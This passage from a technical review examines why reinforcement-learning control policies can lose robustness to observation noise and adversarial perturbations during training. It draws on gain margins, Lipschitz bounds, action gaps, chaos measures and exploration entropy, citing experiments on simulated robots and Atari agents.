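The earlier leaning-robot model, in which the policy corrects a share k of the lean it observes, illustrates this. Suppose the push is now random, with variance 1, and the reward is the negative of the squared lean. The policy trains on accurate observations, and the noisy test adds an independent error with variance 1 to each observation. The average squared lean is 1/(k(2 − k)) with accurate observations and (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)) with noisy ones. The robot is stable if the gain factor stays below 2/k.

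| Correction k | Squared lean, accurate observations | Squared lean, noisy observations | Gain factor at which stability ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.32 | 20 |
| 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.62 | 3.2 |
| 1 (optimum) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 5.26 | 24.3 | 1.05 |

Suppose training starts with weak corrections, at k = 0.1, and gradually moves to k = 1. The gain margin shrinks throughout. With noisy observations, the policy improves until k reaches about 0.62 and then gets worse, and every policy between k = 1/3 and k = 1 performs better than the final one. If training instead starts with excessive corrections, at k = 1.9, it reaches the same final policy, but the gain margin and the performance under noise both improve throughout.

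Untrained networks often respond only weakly to their observations, so starting at k = 0.1 may be more realistic. The Hopper policies that gave up distance before a fall to gain speed may have changed in a similar way. But real policies have many parameters, and their corrections can become stronger in some situations and weaker in others.

In an unstable system like Doyle's, the margin usually has to rise before training can trade any of it for reward. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) notes that policy gradient methods need a starting controller that already stabilises the system, because otherwise the gradient is not well defined. A controller that barely stabilises it has almost no margin to lose. Venkataraman and Seiler report only the best controllers from their searches, so it isn't known whether the margin peaked partway through any search.

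One could look for such a peak using saved checkpoints of a neural policy. For each checkpoint, one would multiply the robot's actions by a factor and raise or lower that factor until the robot falls. Multiplying the observations instead would test sensor errors directly. The two tests may give different results in a nonlinear system with several sensors.

### When policy improvement preserves robustness

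For some problems and algorithms, every policy produced during training is guaranteed to stay within a given robustness limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H-infinity Robustness Guarantee*, studied controllers of the form u = −Kx, where x is the exact state. They required the controlled system to amplify disturbances of any frequency by less than a factor γ. Such a system also stays stable if its true dynamics differ from the model, provided the modelling error amplifies signals by less than 1/γ.

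They proved that two algorithms keep every successive controller within this limit, even though neither algorithm checks the limit nor corrects violations. One is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for the states that the system tends to visit. The other, Gauss–Newton, also adjusts for the curvature of the cost. The proof uses a matrix whose existence proves that the current controller meets the limit. If the update is small enough, a slightly altered matrix proves the same for the next controller. Repeating this argument for each update shows that the controllers stay within the limit for the whole run.

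The guarantee depends on several conditions. The system and controller are linear, and the controller sees the exact state. The starting controller must already meet the limit, and the updates must stay below a stated size. The objective also differs from ordinary reward. One version is approximately

$$\text{average cost}+\frac{1}{4\gamma^2}\times\text{variance of the cost}$$

so a tighter limit puts more weight on variability. This doesn't contradict the argument from Doyle's example, because here the objective does contain a term related to robustness. As γ grows, that term disappears and the objective becomes the ordinary average cost.

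The choice of algorithm matters because the cost stays finite at the edge of the permitted set, so an update can lower the cost and still cross the limit. In one test, the researchers set the limit, γ, 0.001% above the starting controller's worst-case amplification. They report that ordinary policy gradient broke the limit even with a step size of 10⁻⁷, though elsewhere the paper describes every method as staying within it. They leave open whether any fixed step size would keep ordinary policy gradient within the limit.

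In three larger tests, the optimised controllers were much more robust than the starting ones, which took no action. Worst-case amplification fell from 3.39 to 0.09 for a controller with 225 parameters, from 13.04 to 0.14 with 3,600, and from 15.52 to 0.14 with 8,100. The limits on amplification were 10, 15 and 20, so they can't have forced such a large improvement. Minimising the objective also reduced the worst case. However, the paper gives only the start and end values, so an intermediate controller could have been even more robust.

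Robustness also took little away from average performance in a smaller problem, where tightening γ from 5 to 1 lowered the final controller's worst-case amplification by 20%, from 1.01 to 0.81, and raised its average amplification by only 2%. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, worked out when robustness sacrifices more performance. For a controller that sees the exact state, their upper limit on the performance lost is proportional to 1/γ⁴, so halving γ multiplies the limit by 16. The limit is also inversely proportional to how easily the controller can steer the system in its least controllable direction. When the controller has only partial measurements, states that are both hard to steer and hard to infer make the loss worse.

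Newer results extend some of this theory. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) proves that for a broad class of these problems, every controller where the gradient is zero is globally optimal, so gradient methods can't converge to a suboptimal one. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* gives a policy gradient method for noisy measurements that keeps the system stable after every update. But a stable system can still have little margin, as Doyle's optimal controller shows. For neural networks, *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) gives a training method that enforces the margin directly by moving the controller, after each training step, into a set for which a chosen disk margin can be certified.

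### Robust policies with low returns

Recent tests on simulated robots only partly support what the control results would suggest, that fragile neural policies achieved their high returns by giving up robustness. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises return under the most harmful observation perturbation it can find. They also introduced a variant called BARPO. Its training adversary works like the maximal-action-difference attack instead of trying to minimise return, and its objective also rewards clean return.

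The researchers trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median performance. The table gives clean return and the lowest average return across six attacks on the observations, with the environment's physics unchanged.

| Task (ε) | PPO, clean | PPO, attacked | ARPO, clean | ARPO, attacked | BARPO, clean | BARPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
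| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

ARPO's policies were more robust than PPO's, but their clean returns were 32% to 72% lower. That gap overstates the conflict between return and robustness, because BARPO did better than ARPO on both measures in every task. In Hopper and Walker2d, BARPO also had a higher clean return than PPO, so PPO's policies didn't need to be so fragile to achieve their returns in those two tasks. In HalfCheetah and Ant, BARPO's clean return was 4% and 7% below PPO's, which may reflect a real but modest trade-off.

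Li and colleagues attribute ARPO's low returns to its objective being hard to optimise. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever a policy is fragile. Fragile policies can therefore separate two groups of robust policies, so that small improvements never lead from the worse group to the better one. In a task with two states and two actions, training from about a third of starting policies ended at a robust policy with a low return. A weaker adversary lowers the objective less for the fragile policies between the groups, which makes better policies easier to reach. Even without the reward for clean return, BARPO's clean returns were 75% to 156% higher than ARPO's. Its returns under the worst attack were 4% higher in Hopper and 61% to 209% higher in the other tasks.

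The researchers also argue that ordinary and adversarial training have the same best policy, so optimality and robustness need not conflict in principle. Their proof assumes that a perturbation never changes which action is best. This can hold in a game where the same move is best across many similar images, but it fails in Doyle's system, where the best action changes with every reading, and is doubtful for robots that continuously adjust their joints.

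These experiments compare policies at the end of training. The published training curves track only clean return, so they don't show whether the PPO policies were more robust earlier.

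## Do changes in the network make later policies more sensitive?

Training makes a network's output depend more on its input. It is much less clear whether small perturbations also do more harm late in training, because few studies have measured a network's sensitivity across checkpoints.

An altered observation lowers return by changing the policy's action, which then alters the rest of the episode. How much the action changes depends on the network, while the effect on the rest of the episode depends on the task and on how well the policy recovers. Training can increase one of these effects while reducing the other.

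In the leaning-robot model, the policy corrects a share k of the lean it observes, so an observation error δ changes the correction by kδ. Each later step multiplies the resulting lean by 1 − k. If training raises k from 0.2 to 0.8, the same error changes the action four times as much, but the resulting lean shrinks by 80% per step instead of 20%. Continual noise therefore causes about 2.5 times as much lean, rather than four times as much.

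### How large a perturbation can an action survive?

Suppose that a network gives every action a score and the policy takes the action with the highest one, as a DQN agent does with its estimated action values. The network's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

$$|Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a)|\le L\,\lVert s-\hat s\rVert$$

holds for every action a and every pair of inputs. It is the steepest slope found anywhere in the network. The distance here is the largest change in any coordinate, to match the usual perturbation budget ε.

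The action gap g(s) is the difference between the two highest scores in state s. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's score by at most Lε and raise any other action's score by at most Lε. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2Lε, and the policy keeps its action as long as

$$\varepsilon<\frac{g(s)}{2L}$$

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proves this for networks with L = 1, and rescaling the scores gives the general form.

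In an invented example, the gap in some state falls from 0.6 to 0.2 during training while L rises from 2 to 5, so the safe radius drops from 0.15 to 0.02. At ε = 0.05, the guarantee covers the early policy but not the late one. The late policy's action might still stay the same, because the slope near this state may be much gentler than the network's steepest slope.

L alone is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both L and the gap by ten, so the safe radius stays the same. A DQN agent's values usually grow as its return rises, so L can increase during training without any loss of robustness.

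A small gap between the network's action scores is dangerous only when the gap between the actions' true optimal values is large. If the scores equal the true optimal values, a perturbation can only switch the policy to an action whose value is within 2Lε of the best. Each mistake then lowers the return by at most 2Lε, and all of them together lower it by at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), however small the gaps are. Smaller gaps allow more mistakes but make each one less harmful.

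The learning rule also affects the gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) studied advantage learning, a rule that updates an action's value by also subtracting a fraction α of the amount by which that value falls short of the best action's. If a table stores the values exactly, every gap converges to 1/(1 − α) times its ordinary size, or ten times for α = 0.9. In an episode of the Atari game Space Invaders, agents trained with advantage learning had much larger gaps than ordinary DQN agents.

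Larger gaps of this kind protect against errors in the estimated values, but they may do little against perturbed observations, because the rule multiplies the differences between actions by the same factor in every state and so makes them change more steeply too. Bellemare and colleagues compared trained agents and did not track the gap during training.

Robot policies usually output continuous actions, such as the force at each joint, so they have no action gap. For these continuous policies, a perturbation of size ε can move the action by at most Lε.

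### From changed actions to lost return

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a bound on the return that a policy can lose when its action probabilities change:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-V_\varepsilon(s)\big]\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

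V_π is the value without an adversary, V_ε is the value under the worst permitted adversary, and R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. D_TV is the total variation distance, which for a finite set of actions is half the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The bound is very loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D_TV is 19,802 R_max. A state's value always lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so an adversary can lower it by at most 200 R_max. Once D_TV exceeds about 0.01, the bound is larger than this maximum loss and is therefore uninformative.

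If a policy draws a single continuous action from a normal distribution, and a perturbation changes only the mean, D_TV reaches 0.01 when the mean moves by 2.5% of the standard deviation. If the actions become less random during training, a smaller shift in the mean produces the same D_TV. For a DQN agent that always takes its highest-scoring action, D_TV is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees no loss or gives no information.

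The bound is still a reason to penalise changes in action during training, which is how the paper uses it. But it can't rank checkpoints by how much return they would lose, because almost any realistic change in action is too large for the bound to be informative.

### Measurements during training

*LoRN* (2026) measured how an actor network's dependence on its observations changed as it learned. The actor chooses the noise that a generative robot policy turns into movements. The researchers measured the spread of the actor's outputs on the same recorded observations each time, so that changes in the robot's behaviour would not affect the result. A spread of 0 means the actor produces the same output for every observation. On one task, the spread was only 0.08 before training and increased during training.

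This supports the earlier point that untrained networks can nearly ignore their input. But the spread measures how much the actor's outputs differ between situations, so it doesn't show how the actor responds to a small error in its input.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which DQN uses. It moves each state's estimated value towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For a fixed policy with values stored in a table, the error is often a sum of patterns that shrink independently. Each pattern has a number λ, which is close to 1 if the pattern barely changes from one state to the next and −1 if it flips sign at every step. After training time t, the error in a pattern has shrunk by a factor of

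$$e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$$

At γ = 0.99, the rate 1 − γλ is 0.01 for the smoothest pattern and 1.99 for one that flips sign, so the agent learns the most jagged part of the value function about 200 times as fast as the smoothest part. If neural networks learned in the same way, much of the jaggedness would appear early in training. However, networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily, which would delay the jaggedness.

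Lyle and colleagues also saved checkpoints of DQN agents learning Atari games. At each checkpoint, they updated the network on one transition at a time and recorded how much this changed its values for other states. They summarised the results as an update rank, which is low when each update affects many states in a similar way and high when the network learns each state almost separately.

The update rank rose well above that of an untrained network in games with frequent rewards, but stayed low when agents received no reward. A network that learns states separately can give very different values to similar observations, but a high update rank doesn't prove that the network does this.

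Lyle and colleagues tested the effect of perturbations more directly. They trained new networks to imitate finished DQN agents, then added Gaussian noise to the observations. The copies kept their original action more often than the agents did. Copies trained to reproduce only the agent's chosen actions were the most consistent, and they matched or nearly matched the agent's noise-free performance in three of four games.

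Since these copies had learned much the same behaviour, some of the original agents' sensitivity must have come from how their networks represented it. But this doesn't show that the sensitivity grew late in training, because the researchers copied only finished agents. They also measured whether the action changed, not how much return the agents lost.

Evidence from image classifiers is a poor guide to how these effects develop in value-based agents. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) measured how much an update on one example affects others. Less interference was associated with a larger gap between training and test performance in temporal-difference learning, but with a smaller gap in supervised learning with early stopping.

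A value function needs some steepness. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Pong. When the ball is almost at the paddle, a small difference in position can decide the point, so nearby states should have very different values. A network that learns this difference becomes steeper because its values have become more accurate.

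Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 DQN agents with twelve network sizes on simplified Atari games. They took the best checkpoint for each combination of game and network and recorded the steepest slope of its action values over 100,000 steps of play. Smoothness was strongly related to clean performance in Space Invaders but unrelated to it in Breakout. There is thus no general rule that a network becomes steeper or smoother as its score improves, although the study compared different networks rather than successive checkpoints of the same network.

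In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues examined successive stages of training. They trained thousands of agents to cross a grid or steer a robot without a map. Their method calculates the range of outputs a network could produce for a box of inputs. If every output in the range meets a stated safety requirement, the box is safe. If this is unclear, the program splits the box and repeats the calculation. This produces a map of the unsafe inputs and an estimate of the share of the input space they fill.

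The unsafe regions moved unpredictably during training, so two checkpoints could have the same share of unsafe inputs but fail in different situations. Some regions were so small that ordinary test episodes would probably miss them. A checkpoint that passes a test on one set of observations could have become more fragile on other observations, and testers can't reliably predict which ones from another checkpoint's weak points.

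### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to fit new data. One sign is dormant neurons, which produce almost no output whatever the input. Another is a falling effective rank, which means the network represents states with fewer independent features.

Neither change necessarily makes a policy more sensitive. A network with only dormant neurons, for example, gives the same output for every observation, so perturbing the observation cannot change the output. Plasticity loss could still reduce robustness if it left the policy dependent on a few unreliable features, or if it stopped further training from correcting a fragile gait.

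Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied plasticity in SAC agents that learned with noisy observations or actions. They trained the agents for one million steps on three simulated robots: a humanoid, a quadruped and a two-legged walker. To measure plasticity, they trained a network to shift its outputs by random amounts and recorded how much of the error it removed in a fixed number of updates.

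On the two harder tasks, humanoid and quadruped, agents learned better when the researchers reset their networks every 200,000 steps. Across all three tasks, resets helped more as observation noise increased. In the hardest settings, the critic lost most of its plasticity early in training, and noise made this worse. But noise seemed to preserve plasticity in the easier walker task.

These results concern noise during learning, and Bordne and Biedenkapp distinguish between an agent's ability to learn from noisy data and the robustness of a finished policy. Plasticity loss also appeared early, which makes it a doubtful explanation for a decline in robustness that begins only late in training, though the researchers tracked the critic rather than the policy network.

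In a cart-pole study by Glossop and colleagues, agents trained with observation noise did worse at every level of test noise than agents trained without it. But Gu and colleagues found that in HalfCheetah, agents trained without noise lost return faster. Training with noise can make a policy less dependent on exact observations, but it can also prevent the agent from learning the task properly.

### How errors grow during an episode

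A Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two nearly identical runs of a system drift apart. Let d_0 be the distance between their starting states and d_t the distance after t steps. The largest exponent is the value that

$$\frac{\ln(d_t/d_0)}{t}$$

approaches as d_0 shrinks to zero and t then grows without limit. When this exponent is negative, small differences die out. When it is positive, they grow exponentially until they are no longer small. Motion is chaotic if differences grow in this way but the system stays within a limited region.

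Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for policies trained without an adversary. They trained three agents on each of seven simulated tasks with each of three algorithms: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which also learns a model to predict future states. In each test they changed the true starting state by 0.0001 and followed the motion for 1,000 steps. The policies saw accurate observations, and the physics stayed the same.

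When the controller took no action, the exponent was zero. Under SAC and TD3, it was negative in three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, because the policies corrected small differences. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four more complex tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running robot. In one test, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

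A single sensor error can have the same effect, because it changes one action and therefore the next true state. A chaotic system then amplifies the difference, even if every later observation is accurate.

However, chaotic motion does not necessarily lower return. In two runs, a walking robot may soon be at different points in its stride and still earn the same reward. Dreamer V3 made the pole-balancing motion chaotic, but the differences in reward died out. In the four complex tasks, though, small differences in state also led to growing differences in reward.

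Young and Pugeault then tried to make Dreamer V3 less chaotic. They used its model to generate three predictions from the same starting point and penalised the policy when these diverged. They trained both versions without noise, then tested them with Gaussian observation noise. The table gives clean returns, exponents and the effect of the penalty on return under noise.

| Task | Return, original | Return, with penalty | Exponent, original | Exponent, with penalty | Return under noise |
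|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 | Improved |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 | Improved |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 | Similar |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 | Improved |
| Walker Run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 | Improved |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 | Similar |

The penalty helped under noise in four of the six tasks, but changes in the exponent don't explain which ones. In Walker Stand, the exponent fell by 61%, so a small difference took about 11 steps to double instead of 4, yet return under noise hardly changed. In Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose and return under noise improved, perhaps partly because clean return had also improved. The exponent describes how one tiny difference grows, but continual noise adds a new and possibly large error at every step.

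These measurements suggest that training can make motion either more or less stable, depending on the task. They don't show when the change happens, because Young and Pugeault tested only finished policies. For example, the exponent could reach its final value as soon as the robot learns to walk, and stay there for the rest of training.

### Testing the explanation by limiting the slope

If steep networks make policies fragile, limiting the slope should make policies more robust. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) tested this in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, using networks built so that L could not exceed a chosen limit. They trained all the policies with PPO, without an adversary.

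The first task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The best policy without perturbations switches abruptly between opposite forces, so a small sensor error can reverse its action. Limiting L to 4 smoothed these switches and lowered the return without perturbations only slightly, from −153 to −157. In example runs with a small adversarial perturbation or a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, only the limited policy kept the pendulum upright. A limit of 3 harmed performance, probably because the task requires some abrupt switching.

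The second task was Pong, where the score ranges from −21 to 21. The researchers compared an ordinary network with several designs that limit L in different ways. In the table, the steepest slope is the largest they found by searching. The last three columns show the average perturbation size needed to make the policy lose. One attack limited the overall size of the change to the image, and the other limited the change to each pixel. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

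| Network | Limit on L | Steepest slope found | Clean score | Random noise | Attack, overall limit | Attack, limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 | 2.08 |

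Tightening the Sandwich network's limit from 100 to 10 made the policy much more robust to all three kinds of perturbation, while the clean score fell by less than one point. This supports the idea that steepness causes fragility and shows that a policy can play Pong well without the ordinary network's extreme slopes.

But steepness is only part of the explanation. The Cayley network was about 16 times less steep than the ordinary one, yet slightly weaker random noise was enough to make it lose. Steepness is measured in the worst direction, and random noise seldom points that way. The network with spectral normalisation and the Sandwich network with a limit of 100 were equally steep, but an attack had to be twice as large overall to beat the Sandwich network. The two may have differed in their action gaps, or in how large a lead they built before a mistake lost them a point.

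Policies with looser limits also learned to win sooner. Ordinary training might therefore produce steep networks because they let the agent improve quickly. If so, much of the steepness could appear early, while the score is still rising fast. Barbara and colleagues tracked only the clean score during training, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Nie and colleagues used a network with L fixed at 1, so only the action gap determines the safe radius. They trained it to copy the actions of an ordinary policy and added a term that widened the gap wherever the copy agreed with the original. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, instead added random noise to the policy's observations and enlarged the perturbation under which they could guarantee a minimum return. Their guaranteed return was up to twice that of earlier methods.

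Some developers of humanoid robots also limit how sharply a policy's actions can change with its observations. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work did this mainly to stop robots from shaking and usually applied the same limit in every direction.

A single limit can be misleading if sensitivity moves from one direction to another. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) introduced a way to measure a policy's sensitivity to different features of its input, and used it to compare adversarially trained policies with ordinary ones. Applying this measurement to successive checkpoints could show whether sensitivity shifts between features during training.

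Adding noise to the same recorded observations at every checkpoint, as suggested earlier, shows only how much the action changes. To measure how much changed actions lower return, researchers could give each policy accurate observations and add errors of a fixed size directly to its actions. If these errors lower return more at later checkpoints, the learned behaviour has become less able to recover from mistakes.

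If noise changes the actions more at later checkpoints, researchers could look for the cause by training new networks to imitate an early and a late checkpoint, using the same method and amount of data for both. If the two copies are equally sensitive, the difference between the original policies comes from how training changed the network. If the late copy is more sensitive than the early copy, the cause is probably the behaviour itself, which may require sharper distinctions between similar observations.

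## Does reduced exploration make later policies fragile?

An agent usually explores less as training goes on, which may leave it poorly prepared for the unfamiliar states that a faulty observation can lead to. Exploration during training can affect how robust the finished policy is, but no experiment has established that this decline in exploration makes policies more fragile late in training.

### How exploration declines

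Policy entropy measures how random a policy's actions are. For a finite set of actions, the entropy in state s is

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

An agent that chooses among four actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1.39. If it takes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, its entropy is 0.17. If an agent instead draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by 0.69 for each coordinate of the action.

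DQN usually explores with the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Engineers lower ε on a fixed schedule, typically from 1 to 0.1 or less, so exploration declines regardless of how much the agent has learned.

PPO has no such schedule. For robots, it usually draws each action a from a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and learns both. The derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to ln σ is

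$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1$$

Making a good action more likely therefore shrinks σ if the action lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and enlarges it if the action lies further out. Once the mean is close to the best action, most good actions lie near it and σ shrinks. *PPO-CMA* (2018) reports that σ can also shrink too early, which slows learning. Many implementations add an entropy bonus to counteract this.

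SAC maximises the sum of r + αH over the episode, where r is the reward and H is the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) note in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that many versions adjust α during training to keep the entropy at a required level. In those versions, the average randomness of actions stops falling once it reaches that level. If less random actions cause late fragility, these agents should be less prone to it than PPO agents.

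Entropy also falls in language models during training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many of the algorithms used to train them reduce entropy without being designed to. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps in one run with a search agent.

Small changes in randomness add up over an episode. An agent that departs from its usual action on 10% of steps almost never completes a 100-step episode without a departure. If it departs on only 1% of steps, it completes 37% of such episodes without one.

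### Fewer states and fewer mistakes

An agent that explores less usually visits fewer states. Its network keeps changing, and updates from the states it still visits also alter its actions in states it no longer visits. A robot may therefore lose the ability to recover from a posture it could once handle. If so, late checkpoints should do worse than earlier ones when testers place the robot in that posture, even with accurate observations. The loss should appear later in DQN, which keeps training on stored experience, than in PPO, which discards each batch after use. This resembles overfitting to training situations, except that the policy could once handle the situations in which it now fails.

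An agent that acts less randomly makes fewer mistakes in training, so it gains less return from leaving a margin for them. Suppose it can walk 10 steps along the edge of a cliff or take a detour that is 2 steps longer. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. If the agent moves in a random one of four directions with probability p, falls from the edge reduce its return by about 10 × p/4 × 100 = 250p per trip. If we ignore the much smaller risk on the detour, the edge becomes the better route when p drops below 0.8%. An agent that takes this route will fall if it makes one step towards the cliff, whatever causes that step. Late checkpoints should therefore lose more return when testers add errors to their actions, even in states that they visit often.

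This second prediction depends on the algorithm. PPO and SAC optimise the return the agent gets with its random actions included. SARSA, which learns action values, also takes these actions into account, because it updates Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. DQN updates towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·), which assumes that the agent will take no more random actions, so it will rate the edge route highest even while ε is large. A falling ε changes which states the agent visits, but not which route DQN treats as best.

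### Random actions and altered observations

Practice in recovering from mistakes should help with any disturbance, but it doesn't make a policy less sensitive to its input. In the leaning-robot model, where the policy corrects a share k of the observed lean and random pushes have variance 1, suppose that training adds a random error with variance v to each action. The average squared lean is then

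$$\frac{1+v}{k(2-k)}$$

This is lowest at k = 1 for any v, so training with random actions produces the same policy as training without them. Training with observation noise of variance 1 would instead lower k to about 0.62.

Altered observations can also cause mistakes that random actions rarely produce, such as the steady error from a sensor that always reads too high.

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a cart-pole task without added disturbances, then disturbed the observations, the actions or the pole itself. A single brief error in the observations hardly affected any agent, but a repeating sawtooth-shaped error quickly brought returns to zero. The agents generally withstood disturbed actions better than disturbed observations, although the two disturbances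 are measured in different units, so their sizes aren't comparable.

The researchers also trained agents with noisy actions, which brought no clear improvement even when actions were noisy in the test, though most of these agents already did well in that test and had little to gain. Training PPO with strong random taps on the pole helped slightly against strong taps in the test, but this benefit shrank as training continued to 2 million steps.

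### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

Maximum-entropy training, of which SAC is an example, does give some provable robustness. Eysenbach and Levine showed that maximising reward plus entropy also maximises a lower limit on the return that a policy gets when an adversary changes the reward or the environment's dynamics. The adversary has a budget B, which restricts how much less likely it can make transitions that were common in training. It can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. For a finite set of actions and episodes of T steps,

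$$B\ \ge\ T\times\text{average policy entropy}$$

If T is 100 and the average entropy falls from 1 to 0.1, the guaranteed budget drops from 100 to 10. The policy's actual robustness may not fall by as much, since the policy may withstand far more than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem assumes that the policy sees the true state, so its guarantee does not cover altered observations. It also requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the user cares about. This reward is based on the logarithm of the original reward and on how random the environment is.

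In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an adversary had moved. Agents trained with and without the entropy term both succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and at larger shifts neither did. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the other always took the same one.

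In another test, the researchers moved a puck while the robot was pushing it. Only agents trained with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large shifts, so the small bonuses common in PPO may do little for robustness. The Hopper agent that handled the widest range of torso weights also received an entropy bonus, but it was trained against an adversary too.

### Exploration and altered observations in experiments

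In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) report the most direct test with noisy observations. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five entropy settings, with accurate observations and no adversary. The entropy bonus fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective after that.

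The researchers then added Gaussian noise to the observations and measured how much the cost rose relative to its noise-free value. In the Lorenz system, the cost generally rose less for policies that had started with a larger bonus. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, a larger bonus made the policies more robust up to a point and less robust beyond it.

The effect of early exploration thus lasted long after the bonus ended. This counts against the idea that a policy loses its robustness as soon as exploration declines. However, the researchers tested only finished policies, so the benefit could have been larger when the bonus ended. They also compared initial bonuses rather than final entropies, so the policies may have kept different amounts of randomness after the bonus ended.

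The entropy bonus may have protected these policies by leading training to smoother networks, rather than by giving the agents more states or mistakes to learn from. The product of the norms of a network's layers, which puts an upper limit on how steeply its output can change with its input, followed much the same pattern as the loss under noise.

Results from attacks on Atari agents are less consistent. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, compared ε-greedy exploration with NoisyNet, which explores by adding learned amounts of noise to the network's parameters. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong and, when returns were close to converging, began FGSM attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.004. The attacks altered each observation with a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1. At 0.2 and 0.4, both kinds of agent got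 worse and then recovered while the attacks continued, but neither recovered at 0.8 or 1.

When the researchers later tested the agents with every observation attacked, the ε-greedy agents scored higher than the NoisyNet agents in all cases. But the ε-greedy agents had taken longer to start recovering, and the researchers suggest that this delay gave them more experience with perturbed states. If so, the advantage came from adversarial training rather than the exploration method.

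Behzadan and Munir (2018) got the opposite result in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*. They used almost the same budget, 1/255, on three games, but compared agents trained without attacks. NoisyNet lost less than ε-greedy in every game. This is weak evidence because there were only two agents per method and game. Neither study tested whether robustness changed as exploration declined.

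### Which states has the agent seen?

A policy can act more randomly than another and still visit fewer states. For example, an agent whose random actions keep it close to a single path sees fewer states than a deterministic agent that follows a winding route through much of the environment.

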